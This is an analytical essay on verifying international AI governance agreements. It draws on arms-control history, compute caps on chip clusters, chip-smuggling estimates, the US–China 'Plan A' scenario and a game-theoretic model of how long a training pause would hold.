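Long-range missiles became easier to limit once they looked different from space rockets. When the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and for space flight. The Americans therefore asked to inspect both, and the Soviets, who were also behind in missiles, refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from a few well-known sites. American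 intelligence could tell them apart, and the United States stopped asking for inspections.

When a technology has many uses, inspectors see more than the treaty requires. In a 2020 article, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that arms control is rare because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to make the inspected country less safe. Vaynman and Volpe find this problem in the American and Soviet talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, along with the difficulty of telling weapons from other spacecraft. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators often asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Inspections might have settled such doubts, but by then satellites supported ordinary military forces and many businesses. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that disclosing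 information about them could create "an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Governments still allow inspections because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about either.

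Vaynman and Volpe group AI with anti-satellite weapons and expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". Their argument applies best to a ban on military AI. A cap on training compute would cover civilian and military models alike, so inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. They would still have to recognise training, which can consist mostly of inference, as it did for AlphaGo Zero. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data, so their forecast for AI rests on what happened with drones, satellites and other complete weapons.

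*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, is more hopeful. Even on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, it finds that governments could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. This mainly addresses the worry about telling one use of computing from another. Protecting secrets looks harder, because AI chips handle companies' code, customers' data and military work, and an inspector who can identify a training run may learn something about all of them.

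### Clusters of sixteen chips

Any rule about which computers to monitor leaves others unmonitored. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s only in monitored facilities, and it separately limits the size of training runs. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect ordinary computer owners or many small laboratories. MIRI has since widened its definition of a cluster, according to its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026).

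A company that would have bought 64 chips might buy only 16 to stay out of the monitoring system, and its researchers might turn to small experiments they would not otherwise have done. The company would be obeying the treaty, and the extra experiments would be redirection in the strict sense, like a cruiser built just under 10,000 tons. They could matter a good deal, since by Barnett's count many past innovations would have fit within such a limit.

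Hiding a larger cluster or doing research that the treaty bans is cheating rather than redirection. Negotiators can respond to lawful work below a limit by lowering the limit or accepting the work, but cheating requires better detection and stronger penalties.

The American chip controls led to both lawful redirection and smuggling. For years, Chinese companies could lawfully rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, but smuggling the same chips into China was always illegal. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing in China. Those chips do not count as redirection, because they got in through a failure of enforcement rather than a gap in the rules.

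### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly monitor nearly all AI computing. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction".

The two governments first declare what computing they have, and the world temporarily stops training new models. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, inspectors would probably check the pause by verifying that chips run only existing models.

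Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes how the governments would count the chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so auditors could follow each new chip from the factory to a licensed customer. Most existing chips are in enormous data centres, and sales records would help find the rest. The plan estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. They would move these to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors could see what the other's chips were doing.

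Training then resumes, but only in the audited clusters and below a capability limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, the countries pause training again and use these systems to work on making more powerful AI safe. In the scenario, this pause ends around 2040.

The monitoring equipment is not ready, and Astral Codex Ten expects it to take one or two years to develop. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify an agreement.

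The smuggling estimates, whose upper end is more than five times the lower, make the figure of 98.5% look optimistic. But Epoch AI worked from outside, using indictments and press reports, while Plan A assumes that both governments help with the search. Plan A calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason it argues against keeping the arrangement for many decades.

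### A pause with less and less warning

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses an economic model to examine how long two rival countries would keep to a pause in which both freeze the capability of their AI but continue to acquire chips. A secret project that starts later in the pause has more computing power, so it needs less time to reach the other country's frozen level.

In the main example, the pause lasts 36 months and one country starts six months behind. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. The follower gets 81% of its early progress from what it learns from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. Computing doubles every six months. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing, so research speed doubles every year.

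Each government compares four outcomes, to which Gan gives these values:

| Outcome | Value to a country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and gets away with it | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

If monitors discover a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up racing. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of discovery, q, is high enough that

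2.5 ≥ 1.0 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q)

This gives a q of about 32%. Monitors have to reach that chance within the catch-up time, so a shorter catch-up time requires more intensive monitoring:

discoveries per month that monitors must be able to make = 0.383 ÷ catch-up time in months

Gan sets each country's cost at 27 times this rate. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. Applying his formula at three levels of cost gives:

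| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | If monitoring costs half as much | If it costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 1.72 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 2.02 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 2.91 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 3.60 |

At the baseline monitoring cost, both countries have reason to cooperate through month 18.9, when the cost of enough monitoring reaches 1.5. If monitoring costs twice as much, it is too expensive from the first day and the agreement never starts. If it costs half as much, cooperation still holds when the model stops applying at month 31.8. The model stops there because only about four months of the pause remain, so the planned restart would come before a secret project could catch up.

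These dates come from an illustrative model and do not predict how long a real treaty would last. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and to control of AI, which produce the numbers 3.2, 2.5, 1.0 and 0.6. Small changes in other inputs also change the results. Cooperation holds only through month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart its programme after a discovery, or if computing doubles every three months. If the follower has as much computing as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and at the basic cost no agreement is possible. If the countries also commit to matching safety research and can verify it, cooperation lasts through month 25.5.

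Two of the assumptions seem especially doubtful. A 32% chance of discovery leaves the cheat a 68% chance of success, and a government that feared for its survival would surely want better odds. The model also assumes that a country loses its position once a rival passes its frozen level, yet in Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out the whole pause after a secret advance still reaches the final capability level first.

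The basic mechanism is more convincing than the dates. If chips keep accumulating while capability stays the same, each country has less warning of a secret advance, even though the visible gap between them has not changed. This growth in computing is not redirection in Gan's model, which assumes the same rate with or without an agreement. It could become redirection in practice if governments barred from training stronger models buy extra chips in case the agreement fails.

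An agreement could slow this process by limiting chips as well. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need ten years or more to rebuild. The researchers decided against dismantling them because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

Plan A instead calls for more data centres during the agreement. It would put China's new ones in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. If the agreement collapsed, each country would supposedly destroy its own chips to keep them out of the other's hands, which is a lot to ask of governments in a crisis. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, supports the extra building only if this destruction is reliable.

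### The costs of watching more

Gan's monitoring cost covers resources but leaves out the damage from revealing secrets, which may be greater. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, put the cost of the initial monitoring hardware at less than $10 billion and the increase in the price of each new data centre at 0.1–1%. They also report that about 99% of the computing that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare.

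Under Plan A, the *AI 2040 transparency plan* would make almost all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs public immediately. Inspectors could not steal published information, but companies would lose their trade secrets, and publication would not protect military work on the same chips. It would also help the follower catch up, which gives the leader less warning in Gan's model. But it might make monitoring cheaper, which would help the agreement last. Gan does not estimate which effect would be larger.

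Trade would also suffer under Plan A, because factories could sell AI chips only to licensed customers, in a system that the United States and China had designed. Other countries would get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates, but very little say in the rules. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft treaty would also hurt the AI industry and financial markets, and that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They propose joint international controls and narrow legal powers as safeguards. They consider uncontrolled development more dangerous, because it could leave between one and ten people in charge of a superintelligence.

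The loss of privacy depends on how small a cluster inspectors have to watch. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years to keep the same level of capability out of unmonitored clusters. If they become six times as efficient each year, it would take about a year and a half. After that, the rules would start to cover consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and call it "certainly not morally desirable" to try.

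Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that Plan A can leave consumer computers alone for now, because a dangerous project would need 5–10% of all the world's computers and could not stay secret. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to roughly double, the plan's suggested response is a tradable quota on consumer chips, a redesign that makes them useless for training AI, or both. A redesign would restrict what people can do with their own computers, but it would protect their privacy better than inspections, since nobody would have to look at what they were doing.
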